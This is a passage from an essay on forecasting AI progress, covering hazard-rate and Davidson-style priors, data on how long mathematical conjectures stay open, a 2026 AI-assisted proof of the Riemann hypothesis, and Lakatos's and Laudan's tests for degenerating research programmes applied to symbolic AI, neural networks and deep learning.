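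Suppose instead that a solvable problem has a constant hazard rate of 2 percent a year, so that it is no closer to being solved after 50 years than it was at the start. The chance that it stays open for *t* years is then e^(−0.02*t*), or 0.37 for 50 years. The chance of eventual success falls from 0.8 to about 0.60, and the chance of success in the next ten years falls from 0.145 to about 0.11. In the previous case, the ten-year chance rose after the same 50 years without a solution, starting from the same prior. So we can't tell from the years alone whether a breakthrough is overdue or getting less likely.

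Years without a solution do little to distinguish hard problems from impossible ones. Suppose someone thinks a problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 10 percent chance of being solved each year, hard, with a 0.5 percent chance, or impossible. After 50 years without a solution, the probability that it is easy has dropped from 33 percent to less than 1, while "hard" is at 44 percent and "impossible" at 56. The failures have nearly ruled out "easy" but have barely helped to decide between the other two. Similarly, AI's record up to the 1980s was very good evidence against Simon's ten-year predictions of 1957, but much weaker evidence for Dreyfus's view that there was a limit.

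### When nobody knows the hazard rate

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for someone who has no idea how likely success is. If every value between 0 and 1 is initially considered equally likely to be the true chance of success per attempt, then after *n* failures in a row, the next attempt has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20 percent chance by 2036.

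Davidson thought this was far too high. With no failures yet, the rule gives 1/2, so someone who used it in 1956 would have put the chance of success within a year at 50 percent and within ten years at 91 percent. Counting in months would have raised the ten-year figure to 99 percent, though the choice of unit shouldn't matter. Davidson therefore lets the user choose *f*, the probability that the very first attempt succeeds. After *n* failures, the chance for the next attempt is

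1 / (*n* + 1/*f*)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *f* is 1/2. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior because the choice of *f* draws on common sense and historical comparisons but not on details of AI research. The central value is *f* = 1/300, which implies about an even chance of success within 300 years. With that value, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of success by 2036 is about 4 percent.

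Pessimists learn little from failure because they expected it. Davidson points out that an estimate for 2036 much below 5 percent would have to rest mainly on a belief one could have held before the research began, that the job would take hundreds or thousands of years. A critic may have good reasons for this belief, and Dreyfus meant his argument about relevance to be one, but the belief can't come from the 64 years without a solution.

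The table compares these assumptions. Every row starts from a 0.8 chance that the problem can be solved, and the last column gives the number of years without a solution that would lower this chance to 0.1.

| Timing, if the problem can be solved | Eventual success after 50 empty years | Success in the next ten years, at the start and after 50 empty years | Empty years until eventual success falls to 0.1 |
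|---|---|---|---|
| Date spread evenly over 100 years | 0.67 | 0.08, then 0.13 | 97 |
| Constant hazard rate of 2% a year | 0.60 | 0.145, then 0.11 | 179 |
| Laplace's rule (*f* = 1/2) | 0.07 | 0.73, then 0.01 | 35 |
| Davidson's formula, *f* = 1/100 | 0.73 | 0.07, then 0.05 | about 3,500 |
| Davidson's formula, *f* = 1/300 | 0.77 | 0.026, then 0.022 | about 10,500 |

After 50 years without a solution, only someone who expected success almost immediately has to give up hope. On the other assumptions, the chance of eventual success falls quite slowly, so a critic needs some further argument to conclude that a project unsolved for decades will never succeed. It is much easier to justify predicting that a project will miss a ten-year target. In every row except Laplace's, that prediction was already likely to be right on the first day.

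### Measuring effort instead of time

McCarthy pointed out how few people worked on common sense, and the same formula shows how much that matters. Suppose that the search needs up to 100 units of effort, with success equally likely at any point, and that researchers have done only ten. A solvable problem would still be open nine times out of ten, so the chance of eventual success would fall only from 0.8 to 0.78, even if the ten units took half a century.

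Davidson tried two clocks of this kind. One advances a step each time the total years researchers have spent on AI grows by 1 percent. Davidson set it to match the calendar for a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research. But the number of AI papers had grown by 11.4 percent a year, so the clock ran faster for AI, and the central estimate for 2036 rose from 4 percent to 8 percent. The other clock advances with each 1 percent increase in the most computing anyone has used to develop a single system. The price of computing had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion since 1956, and spending was rising quickly. This clock gave an estimate of 15 percent, partly because Davidson put half the weight on versions in which serious attempts began only recently.

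Papert complained that Dreyfus ignored the size and speed of computers. This complaint makes sense if we judge a method's lack of success by the computing power it had, rather than by the number of years that passed, because we would expect even a good method to fail on a machine that is far too small.

Effort can also count against a programme. When many people and a lot of money go into a problem and it remains unsolved, the case for failure grows faster than the number of years suggests. On both of Davidson's alternative clocks, the lack of success by 2020 is more surprising than it is on the calendar, so it lowers the estimate by more. It also matters where the effort goes. A thousand people who try small variations on one idea mostly explore the same possibilities. The enormous effort that went into Cyc, for example, is a lot of evidence about Lenat's method but not much about whether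 machines can have common sense.

### How long problems have stayed open

Historical data could replace some of these guesses. The best records come from mathematics, where we usually know when a problem was posed and when it was solved. Solution times vary widely. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists four conjectures proved since 1960. The Adams conjecture took 8 years, the Weil conjectures 24, the Burnside conjecture 60 and the Heawood conjecture 78.

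A list of solved problems makes the waiting time look too short, because it leaves out everything that is still open. In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50 percent chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia, of which 60 had been solved and 84 were open. The data fitted reasonably well with a constant chance of about 1 percent a year that an open conjecture would be solved, which means an average wait of about 100 years.

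Hisano and Sornette did not put much trust in their own result. The number of mathematicians had grown throughout the period, which could hide the true pattern, and conjectures resolved within a few years are often too obscure to get onto such a list. Other curves also fitted about as well. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal used a method that accounts for how long each unsolved problem has been open, and estimated that half of all notable conjectures are still open after 117 years, a hazard rate of about 0.6 percent a year. Bergal's list has similar biases, because people may remember an old conjecture better if somebody solved it, and may call a conjecture notable because it was hard.

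Hisano and Sornette put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41 percent, which looks much too high on their own assumptions. A rate of 1 percent a year gives exactly this figure for the whole 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But 41 of those years had already passed without a solution by 2012. For the remaining 12, the same rate gives only 11 percent. They say that they also allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, which would raise the figure somewhat, but the match with 1971 suggests that they counted years in which everyone knew the problem had stayed open. (Nobody had solved it by the end of 2024.)

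If AI problems were like these conjectures, sixty years without a solution would not be unusual. A solvable problem with a 1 percent chance of being solved each year has a 55 percent chance of staying open that long, so a prior of 0.8 that the problem is solvable falls only to 0.69. Technology may be a better comparison. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields reached, with a median time of 75 years, but this is again a list of successes. Davidson adjusted for that by hand, because nobody keeps a good record of the ambitious goals that people gave up on.

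### Steady work, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

Averages like these combine very different kinds of problem. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that need "grind", which can be reached with hard work and resources, from goals that need insight, meaning a new and unexpected idea. Managers are often quite good at estimating how long grind will take, at least for projects they are not running themselves, but insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and colleagues gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They asked in 2014 how anyone would predict when it would be solved, and said that if building AI was similarly difficult, forecasts of when it would happen would be much less reliable.

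On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after running it through several independent checking programs, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was correct in a joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

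Almost nobody expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. One week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. In August Anthropic had reported that Claude had tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, though it produced a new partial result. The problem had been open for 167 years and one of the best AI systems in the world had just failed to solve it, but neither fact indicated that a proof was three months away.

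The proof looks less sudden when measured by effort instead of years. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports, and the work produced more than 250,000 pages. Those six weeks may have covered more ground than many years of work by a few specialists. Terence Tao had said in March, in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unlinked areas. Either would take insight, but if a machine can try thousands of possible connections, finding the right one starts to depend on grind, in the form of computing power. Keating saw something like this in the October proof, which combined many ideas that people had toyed with and dropped. His first impression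 was that the November proof was quite different, so the point may not apply there.

The hazard rate had clearly changed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor* reports that people solved one of them in 26 years, and AI then solved two in three months. People's rate was one solution in about 160 problem-years, or 0.6 percent a year for each problem, the same as Bergal's rate. AI solved two of the six open problems in three months, which is a rate about 200 times as high. That multiple is imprecise because it rests on only two solutions, but at the old rate the chance of even one solution in those months was about 1 percent.

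A forecaster in August 2026 could have had perfect data on every conjecture since 1600 and still been wrong by a huge factor, because the data described mathematicians working without such tools. Predictions of failure based on a long record have the same weakness, since they assume that future attempts will resemble past ones. Optimists can also generalise too far. A higher hazard rate for conjectures doesn't show that the rate has risen for other problems, because computers can check proofs automatically and few problems outside mathematics and programming allow that.

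### The choices behind the numbers

A critic would be partly right to say that anyone can get any answer from these calculations by picking the right inputs, such as the prior. In the example with the even spread, fifty years without a solution halve everybody's odds, but someone who began at 0.99 ends at 0.98 and someone who began at 0.2 ends at 0.11. Both have drawn the right conclusion from the same evidence, and they still disagree almost completely. The prior also has to be about the right goal, because a high prior for common sense in some kind of machine is not a high prior for symbolic AI.

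The choice of comparison matters just as much. Davidson used four reference classes, including mathematical conjectures and technologies that transformed work and society, and admitted choosing them because they yielded usable numbers, not because they were the most relevant. These classes suggested values of *f* from 1/50 down to 1/3000. Over that range, the calendar estimate for 2036 falls from 12 percent to about 0.5 percent.

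The estimate also depends on when we start counting. With *f* = 1/100, Davidson's estimate for 2036 is 12 percent if serious attempts began in 2000, 8.9 percent if they began in 1956 and 3.3 percent if they began in 1650, when philosophers were starting to describe reasoning as the manipulation of symbols. Someone who says that people have always tried to automate their work could start in 5000 BC and get 0.2 percent, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research, which is absurd. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the estimate rose to 4 or 5 percent.

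Years without a solution should count against a particular approach only from when people began seriously trying it. In 2018, common sense had been an unsolved problem in AI for sixty years, but researchers had spent most of that time on symbolic AI and had hardly begun training large language models on much of the web. It would therefore have been wrong to count all sixty years against neural networks.

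Davidson's formula also has the odd feature of always giving the first year of research the best chance of success. Real projects usually have to get through several stages first. Davidson tested models with such stages, in which the chance of success starts near zero, climbs to a peak and then slowly declines. After about fifty years, their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple formula's. The results are this close because the models contain no information about how many stages are left. Knowing that a programme has finished four of five stages, or has been stuck on the first since it began, is far more useful than knowing its age.

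## Telling a hard problem from a degenerating programme

Two research programmes can be equally old and equally far from their goals even if only one is making progress. Around 1970 the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell such programmes apart. Dreyfus borrowed Lakatos's term when he called symbolic AI a degenerating programme. But his main evidence was the unsolved common-sense problem, and Lakatos did not think an unsolved problem could show that a programme was degenerating.

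### Lakatos's test

Lakatos was responding to Karl Popper, who held that scientists should give up a theory when its predictions turn out to be false. Scientists often keep such theories, and Lakatos thought they were often right to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains why a failed prediction leaves them a choice. An astronomer can't predict where Mars will be tonight from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation alone, but also needs assumptions about the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. If Mars turns up somewhere else, at least one of the laws or assumptions is false, but the astronomer can't work out which by logic alone.

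Lakatos called the central claims of a programme its hard core and the other assumptions its protective belt. When something goes wrong, members keep the core and change the belt. The programme's positive heuristic, a partly worked-out set of hints about what to try next, guides these changes. For example, a Newtonian who finds a planet off course looks for another body whose gravity might be pulling it.

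This could excuse endless stubbornness, so Lakatos judged programmes by what the changes lead to. A change is theoretically progressive if the new version of the theory predicts something surprising that the old version did not, and empirically progressive if some of these new predictions come true. A progressive programme meets both conditions. In a degenerating programme, members adjust the belt only to fit facts they already know, or their new predictions keep failing. One of Lakatos's examples was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, and when it happened in Russia, they found an explanation. By Lakatos's account, none of their explanations led to a successful new prediction.

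Lakatos wrote that every programme, "at any stage of its development, has unsolved problems and undigested anomalies". He included Newton's theory and quantum mechanics as well as Marxism. If the best and worst programmes all have unsolved problems, having them can't be a sign of degeneration.

*A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) applies Popper's standard and reaches a much harsher verdict. It treats Lighthill's evaluation as falsifying the whole AI research programme, and as still applying in 2017. It also describes AI programs as ordinary programs in which programmers express their ideas in code, which fits MYCIN much better than a network that has learned its connection strengths from examples. The larger problem is that anyone who had applied Popper's standard consistently would have told astronomers to drop the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

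### Stellar parallax and Mercury

If the Earth moves, the nearest stars should shift slightly against more distant ones over a year, just as a nearby tree shifts against the hills when you walk past it. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but for nearly three centuries nobody could detect this shift, called parallax. His followers answered that the stars were too far away for it to show. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured a parallax of about a ten-thousandth of a degree. By then astronomers had long accepted that the Earth moves.

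Mercury's orbit gave Newton's followers a similar difficulty. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round the Sun, and in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that it was moving faster than Newton's theory allowed, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. When Uranus had strayed from its calculated path, Le Verrier had worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that spot. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) calls the hypothesis of an unknown planet a textbook case of a progressive programme. Le Verrier tried the same explanation for Mercury and proposed another unseen planet near it. Astronomers searched for decades, but the planet did not exist. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravitation.

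While each difficulty was still open, astronomers could not have told from it whether it threatened the programme. Both discrepancies were tiny. Parallax went undetected for 295 years, until Bessel measured it, while Mercury's orbit went unexplained for only 56, so the difficulty that lasted longer was the harmless one. In both cases the defenders proposed a sensible, checkable repair, and Le Verrier made the same repair twice, succeeding once and failing once.

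Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory until Einstein proposed a better one, even though Newton's turned out to be wrong. It can therefore be reasonable to persist with a programme that will later be replaced. A replaced programme has not necessarily failed in every sense, since astronomers still use Newton's equations for most orbits.

Mercury's orbit also exposed a flaw in the test. Lakatos had at first given credit only for predicting facts that nobody knew yet. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades, so Einstein's explanation would have earned no credit. Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's proposal that a known fact should also count if no rival predicts it and the core of the theory was not devised to explain it. The change matters for AI because it gives a programme credit for abilities its designers were not aiming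 at.

### Why a rival's success changes the verdict

Lakatos used "anomaly" loosely for any fact that a programme had trouble with. Another philosopher of science, Larry Laudan, gave the word a narrower meaning in 1977. In Laudan's usage, as Moser (1991) explains in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, a problem is unsolved if no theory has solved it, and it is an anomaly for a particular theory if a rival has solved it but that theory has not.

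The distinction makes sense because a problem may go unsolved for several reasons. It may be very hard or badly posed, or nobody may have the right instruments. Once a rival programme solves it, we know that it can be solved, and the failure of a programme that still can't solve it is harder to excuse. Mercury's orbit went from an unsolved problem to an anomaly for Newton's theory in 1915 because general relativity explained it, not because anyone had learned anything new about Mercury.

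Laudan rated a theory by the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus its anomalies and its conceptual problems, such as contradictions and vagueness. An anomaly is a problem that the theory hasn't solved but a rival has, and it weighs more if the discrepancy is large or if it has resisted the theory for a long time. So Laudan did count years without a solution against a theory when a rival had already solved the problem.

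A single anomaly still settles very little. The missing parallax was an anomaly for Copernicus in Laudan's sense, because astronomers who believed that the Earth stood still could easily explain it. Copernicus's programme won anyway because it did better overall. Lakatos held that a programme supersedes a rival only if it is progressive while the rival is degenerating, and if it also explains the rival's earlier successes (Allan, 2016, *Imre Lakatos*).

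Moser objects that Laudan's method rewards any makeshift repair that raises the score, which Lakatos's demand for new predictions was meant to prevent. Moser also objects that the method is circular, because Laudan defined rationality by success at solving problems, but we need some standard of rationality to decide what counts as a solution. This difficulty arises in practice in AI, where people disagree about whether a program that passes a test of common sense has solved anything.

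Laudan's distinction is awkward for Dreyfus because neural networks had not solved the common-sense problem in 1992 either, as Dreyfus himself said. It was therefore an unsolved problem for both programmes rather than an anomaly for symbolic AI. It became an anomaly for symbolic AI in about 2019, when language models overtook older reasoning programs on Winograd schemas. Symbolic AI's trouble with learning and pattern recognition did count against it in 1992, because neural networks were starting to succeed there.

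Defenders of symbolic AI had relied on having no rival. Dreyfus quotes Newell and Simon as saying that the main evidence for their view of intelligence was "the absence of specific competing hypotheses". That absence was a fair reason to keep working on symbols but weak evidence that intelligence consists of symbols and rules, and it ended once networks offered another possibility.

### What Dreyfus meant by degeneration

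Dreyfus attributed his definition of a degenerating research programme to Lakatos. As Dreyfus describes it, such a programme starts with great promise and gets impressive results in a limited domain. Researchers extend it to similar problems, and it attracts followers. Then they run into important phenomena that their techniques consistently fail to handle. The programme stagnates, and researchers abandon it as soon as a progressive alternative becomes available.

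Dreyfus's definition leaves out new predictions, which are the core of Lakatos's test. It describes a programme that gets stuck and loses its members, which can happen to good programmes too. Neural network research went through every one of these stages in the 1960s. Rosenblatt's perceptrons attracted a following, researchers failed to solve the harder problems, and most of them left for symbolic AI. Someone who applied the definition in 1975 would have dismissed neural networks, which Dreyfus himself welcomed a decade later.

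Some of Dreyfus's evidence was about popularity. He noted that *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the handbook of the neural network revival, had 6,000 back orders on the day it went on sale in 1986 and that more than 45,000 sets were in print by 1992. He acknowledged that his charge of degeneration could be dismissed as a report of "a transient sociological phenomenon" unless he could show that Lenat's Cyc project was doomed. The charge therefore has little support apart from his argument about searching a growing store of facts, and it adds nothing to that argument.

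Strom and Darden (1996) discussed the charge in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Degenerating Program?*, a review of Dreyfus's book for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Their title refers to artificial intelligence, but Dreyfus had made the charge only against symbolic AI. This matters because a field can be healthy while one of its programmes degenerates, and in the 1990s many AI researchers were switching programmes without leaving the field.

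Lakatos had another idea that would have served Dreyfus better. He called it degeneration when researchers end up solving only problems that they created themselves. In 1968 he made this criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap's work looked productive because he kept solving problems, but each solution raised further problems, and these led him away from his original question.

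Some of the work on the frame problem fits this description. Hanks and McDermott's puzzle about the loaded gun was a difficulty for a particular method of reasoning about change, and Reiter's solution removed a burden that McCarthy's notation had imposed. Meanwhile, nobody had worked out how a program should select the sixteen premises about the trip to the airport. The comparison is a little unfair, because a program that reasons in logic does need to represent change, and necessary work can look like a detour until someone builds on it. But the charge is specific, and a defender could answer it by showing that solving the sub-problems had brought the original goal closer.

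### Can engineers make novel predictions?

Lakatos wrote about sciences that try to explain the world, but much of AI consists of building things. Newell (1983) thought that Lakatos's research programmes were too coarse a unit for writing the history of AI. He reported a common complaint that AI had no theory worthy of the name, and observed that the systems were often more informative than the commentary on them.

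In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) found that researchers commit to a type of model, such as neural networks, and try to overcome its failures without giving it up. These researchers adjust the settings or blame a shortage of data or computing power, much as a Newtonian might blame the telescope. But Dotan and Milli also found that, unlike a theory, a type of model does not consist of hypotheses, at least not in any straightforward way.

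Engineers do make predictions, though. Dotan and Milli point out that people who commit to a type of model expect its success on some problems to carry over to many others. This expectation can fail, so Lakatos's questions still apply in a slightly different form. We can ask whether the method worked on tasks nobody had tried it on before, and whether repairing one weakness helped anywhere else. Zahar's amendment has a counterpart too. Nobody designed GPT-3 to resolve pronouns, so its success on Winograd schemas is stronger evidence for the method than the same score from a program built for that task.

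Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* warns that AI has neglected testing theories and that demonstrations of apparent abilities are often misleading. Winograd's program conversed impressively about blocks, and many people took this as a sign that conversation about other subjects would follow. A demonstration supports a research programme only if someone has predicted what else should work and then tested the prediction.

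A successful programme can also influence the tests. In 2012, neural networks won the annual ImageNet competition in image recognition. Dotan and Milli argue that this victory moved the field towards tests with plenty of data and computing power, where deep learning does best. Other methods often do better with small amounts of data, and may be easier to interpret. Some apparent progress may therefore come from the choice of test, and the best evidence comes from tests that a programme's rivals would have chosen. The Winograd Schema Challenge is a good example, since Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, who proposed it, all came from the tradition that represents knowledge in logic.

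Some research on neural networks is ordinary science, to which the original test applies unchanged. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) discusses networks as models of the brain. Tiny alterations to a picture can make a network misclassify it when a person would not, and critics have concluded that such networks are false models of human vision. Doerig and colleagues instead take the failure as a clue that the models lack some mechanism that makes human vision more robust. They judge the programme highly progressive, but they work in it, so their verdict deserves somewhat less weight. The verdict is also about explaining brains, which a programme could do well without ever producing a useful machine.

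### "Why not wait a bit longer?"

Lakatos set no deadline for giving up on a programme, since one can go a long time without a confirmed prediction and then recover. He said that no "instant rationality" lets anyone recognise the winner in advance. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a deadline, one can always ask, "why not wait a bit longer?"

Feyerabend turned this into a dilemma. If a verdict of degeneration means that researchers must leave, Lakatos's rules will sometimes end a programme that would have recovered, which is the mistake Lakatos accused Popper of making. If the verdict obliges nobody to do anything, the rules hardly differ from "anything goes". Feyerabend compared such rules to a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest anyone. Lakatos answered that his job was to appraise programmes, not to give advice, and that people could stay in a degenerating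 programme as long as they admitted how badly it had done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed reply to the dilemma in Lakatos's surviving letters.

The dilemma is less serious if we only want a forecast. A verdict of degeneration can be evidence that a programme will fail without being an order to stop, just as a doctor can give a poor prognosis without ending treatment. A forecaster needs to know how often programmes recover after such a verdict. Lakatos and his students supplied case studies, which can't answer this, and later evidence went against one of them. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence of large IQ gains from one generation to the next, which heredity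 could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third category for programmes that nobody can fairly judge yet. A stagnant programme has ideas but no way to test them, because of obstacles outside its members' control. The main examples come from fundamental physics, where theory has advanced beyond what current experiments can test. The term is neutral, since a stagnant programme may eventually succeed or fail.

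Branahl applies this only to programmes that are short of tests, not to those short of ideas, which keeps it from excusing every programme in trouble. If results keep coming in and the theorists can't account for them, they have to change the theory or drop it, and the programme can be judged like any other. Cyc's builders could not claim that it was stagnant, because they could test it whenever they liked.

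### The same indicators applied to three programmes

The table puts the same questions to symbolic AI, to neural networks in their lean years, and to deep learning now.

| Indicator | Symbolic AI in the 1980s | Neural networks, 1969–1986 | Deep learning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did repairs bring success on other tasks? | Seldom outside narrow fields | Seldom before the training procedure of 1985 | Often, though unevenly |
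| Had a rival solved what it could not? | Not common sense. Some learning and pattern recognition by the end of the decade | Yes: puzzles, proofs, simple conversation | Mainly exact calculation and proof checking, which conventional software does better |
| Did work on sub-problems bring the goal closer? | Doubtful | Yes, but this became clear only afterwards | Yes, on most tests |
| Did outside obstacles prevent tests? | No | Partly, because computers were small | No, except for cost |

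Symbolic AI in the 1980s does look rather unhealthy. Expert systems like MYCIN were useful, but each new field needed its own rules, and rules about blood infections were no help with a story about a birthday party. Lenat wrote in 1991 that most current AI research he had read about was "stalled". Yet he had made the kind of bold prediction Lakatos wanted, by saying when Cyc would begin to learn mainly by reading. That date was still two years away when Dreyfus published his verdict in 1992. It would have been fairer to say that symbolic AI had one large prediction outstanding and not much else to show on common sense. The charge of degeneration became much stronger after the prediction failed and the project carried on.

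Neural networks looked even worse in 1975. Symbolic programs had solved logic puzzles, proved theorems and obeyed English commands about blocks. Networks had done nothing comparable, so these achievements were anomalies for them in Laudan's sense. A few researchers carried on, such as Kunihiko Fukushima, who in 1980 published a layered network for recognising patterns, but an outsider could easily have missed them. A careful judge using either Lakatos's or Laudan's standard would probably have called the programme degenerating, and as a forecast this would have been badly wrong.

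Branahl's category of outside obstacles only partly helps the judge. Large networks did need computers that nobody had yet. But the exclusive-or network of 1985 needed only a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations to learn its task, which a large computer of 1969 could have finished in minutes. Researchers lacked a dependable training procedure, and a missing idea does not count as an outside obstacle.

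Laudan distinguished between which programme to believe and which to work on. He held that it is always rational to pursue the one with the higher rate of progress, even if its total record is still worse. Researchers following this rule would have taken up neural networks in 1986, when they had just begun to succeed, but not in 1975. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (Von Eckardt, 1990) criticised the rule, using cognitive science as the test case. The rule is weak for forecasting because the rate of progress tends to pick up only after someone has found the missing idea.

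The positive heuristic might have been a better guide. Neural network researchers could say exactly what they were missing, a way to train hidden units. Symbolic AI lacked a way to find the relevant facts, and Lenat's plan was to add more knowledge, which Dreyfus argued would make the search harder. This contrast is easy to see in hindsight, but someone in 1975 could at least have asked each group what it needed next and whether its current methods were likely to produce it.

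### Deep learning as a programme

Deep learning's best claim to be progressive in Lakatos's sense comes from scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's performance improves as its builders use more data and computing power. The usual measure is loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that, over a very wide range, loss *L* falls with the amount of computing *C* roughly as

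*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing reduces the loss by about 11 percent. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. Symbolic AI gave no reason to expect that result. Scaling laws also made an old excuse testable, because when neural network researchers blamed a failure on too little data or computing, others could now ask how much more they needed and check whether it helped.

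The laws forecast a model's loss, but not which abilities it will have at that loss. Researchers found them by experiment, without a theory to explain them. Lakatos wrote, in a passage that Branahl quotes, that a programme is stagnating if its theoretical growth lags behind its empirical growth and it explains chance discoveries only after the fact. By "stagnating" he meant degenerating, not Branahl's neutral category. Deep learning fits this description uncomfortably well, because its engineers regularly find that something works years before anyone knows why.

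*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) concedes that deep learning is famously inscrutable but argues that a theory is beginning to emerge, a mechanics of the learning process. Its evidence includes simplified networks whose learning mathematicians can describe completely, and patterns that recur across different settings and tasks. Engineers can build machines before they have a theory of them, as they did with steam engines for about a century before thermodynamics. The lack of a theory is a bigger problem for predicting how far deep learning will go.

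Critics can accept the scaling laws and use them against the programme. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that these laws severely limit how far language models can reduce the uncertainty of their predictions. Given the exponent in the formula, halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much computing. If making models larger were the only way to make them more reliable, this would be a good reason to expect the effort to stall.

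But a scaling law describes what happens when researchers scale up the same methods, and they can also develop new ones. The best score on SimpleBench roughly doubled in two years, and new training methods contributed a lot to gains like this. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes two prominent researchers who think new methods are essential. Yann LeCun said before leaving Meta that scaling language models would not by itself lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Neither has given up on neural networks. In Lakatos's terms, they want to change the protective belt, so it is a mistake to quote them as evidence against deep learning as a whole.

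Another common charge is that developers just patch each weakness after somebody points it out. They do patch weaknesses, as Newtonians did, and some of the patches are worthless as evidence. When a new model answers the car wash question correctly after the question has become famous, we learn almost nothing about how it will handle a different one. To judge a patch, we have to see whether it helps with problems it was not made for.

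Training models to reason at length does fairly well by this standard. Developers relied heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but the resulting models also got much better at trick questions about everyday scenes. They remained much weaker, though, where everyday reasoning departs from textbook logic, as we would expect if this training works best on tasks like those it used.

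It can also be unclear what belongs to the programme. When a language model passes a sum to a calculator, or writes a proof that the Lean software then checks, symbols and rules do some of the work. Allan notes that even Lakatos admitted that one can identify a programme's hard core only with hindsight. Defenders can therefore count every successful system as deep learning, and critics can credit whatever else the system contains. Both should say what they take the core to be before they see the result. A reasonable version is that networks trained on enough examples can acquire general abilities that nobody writes down for them. Attaching a calculator to such a network doesn't threaten this core, but it would be seriously threatened if developers found that they had to write rules by hand for each new kind of task.

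On the evidence of 2026, deep learning is a progressive programme. Its remaining weaknesses in common sense are mostly unsolved problems rather than anomalies, since no rival handles open-ended everyday situations more reliably. This judgement rests on its recent record, though, and symbolic AI also looked healthy in the late 1960s. To make a proper case that deep learning has started to degenerate, a critic could pick a recent repair, name a task it should help with if the method is as general as its defenders believe, and show that it doesn't help. The case would be stronger if another approach could already do the task.

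## What happened when funders acted on unsolved problems

Between 1966 and 1973, eminent scientists helped bring about funding cuts to machine translation and speech recognition in the United States and to AI research in Britain. Each time, the critics pointed to a problem that nobody could solve. Neural networks lost most of their support in the same period, though not through any single decision. Computers have since overcome all of these problems, but the critics were often right about the methods of their day, and some of them had reasons for cutting that didn't depend on whether anyone could solve the problem.

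### Machine translation

Dreyfus's puzzle about the book in the pen was a variation on an older one by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the philosopher who had called McCarthy's 1958 proposal half-baked. Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation and lost faith in its main goal, fully automatic translation as good as a qualified translator's. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a story in which little John finds the toy box he was looking for: "The box was in the pen." He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work out that this pen is a playpen.

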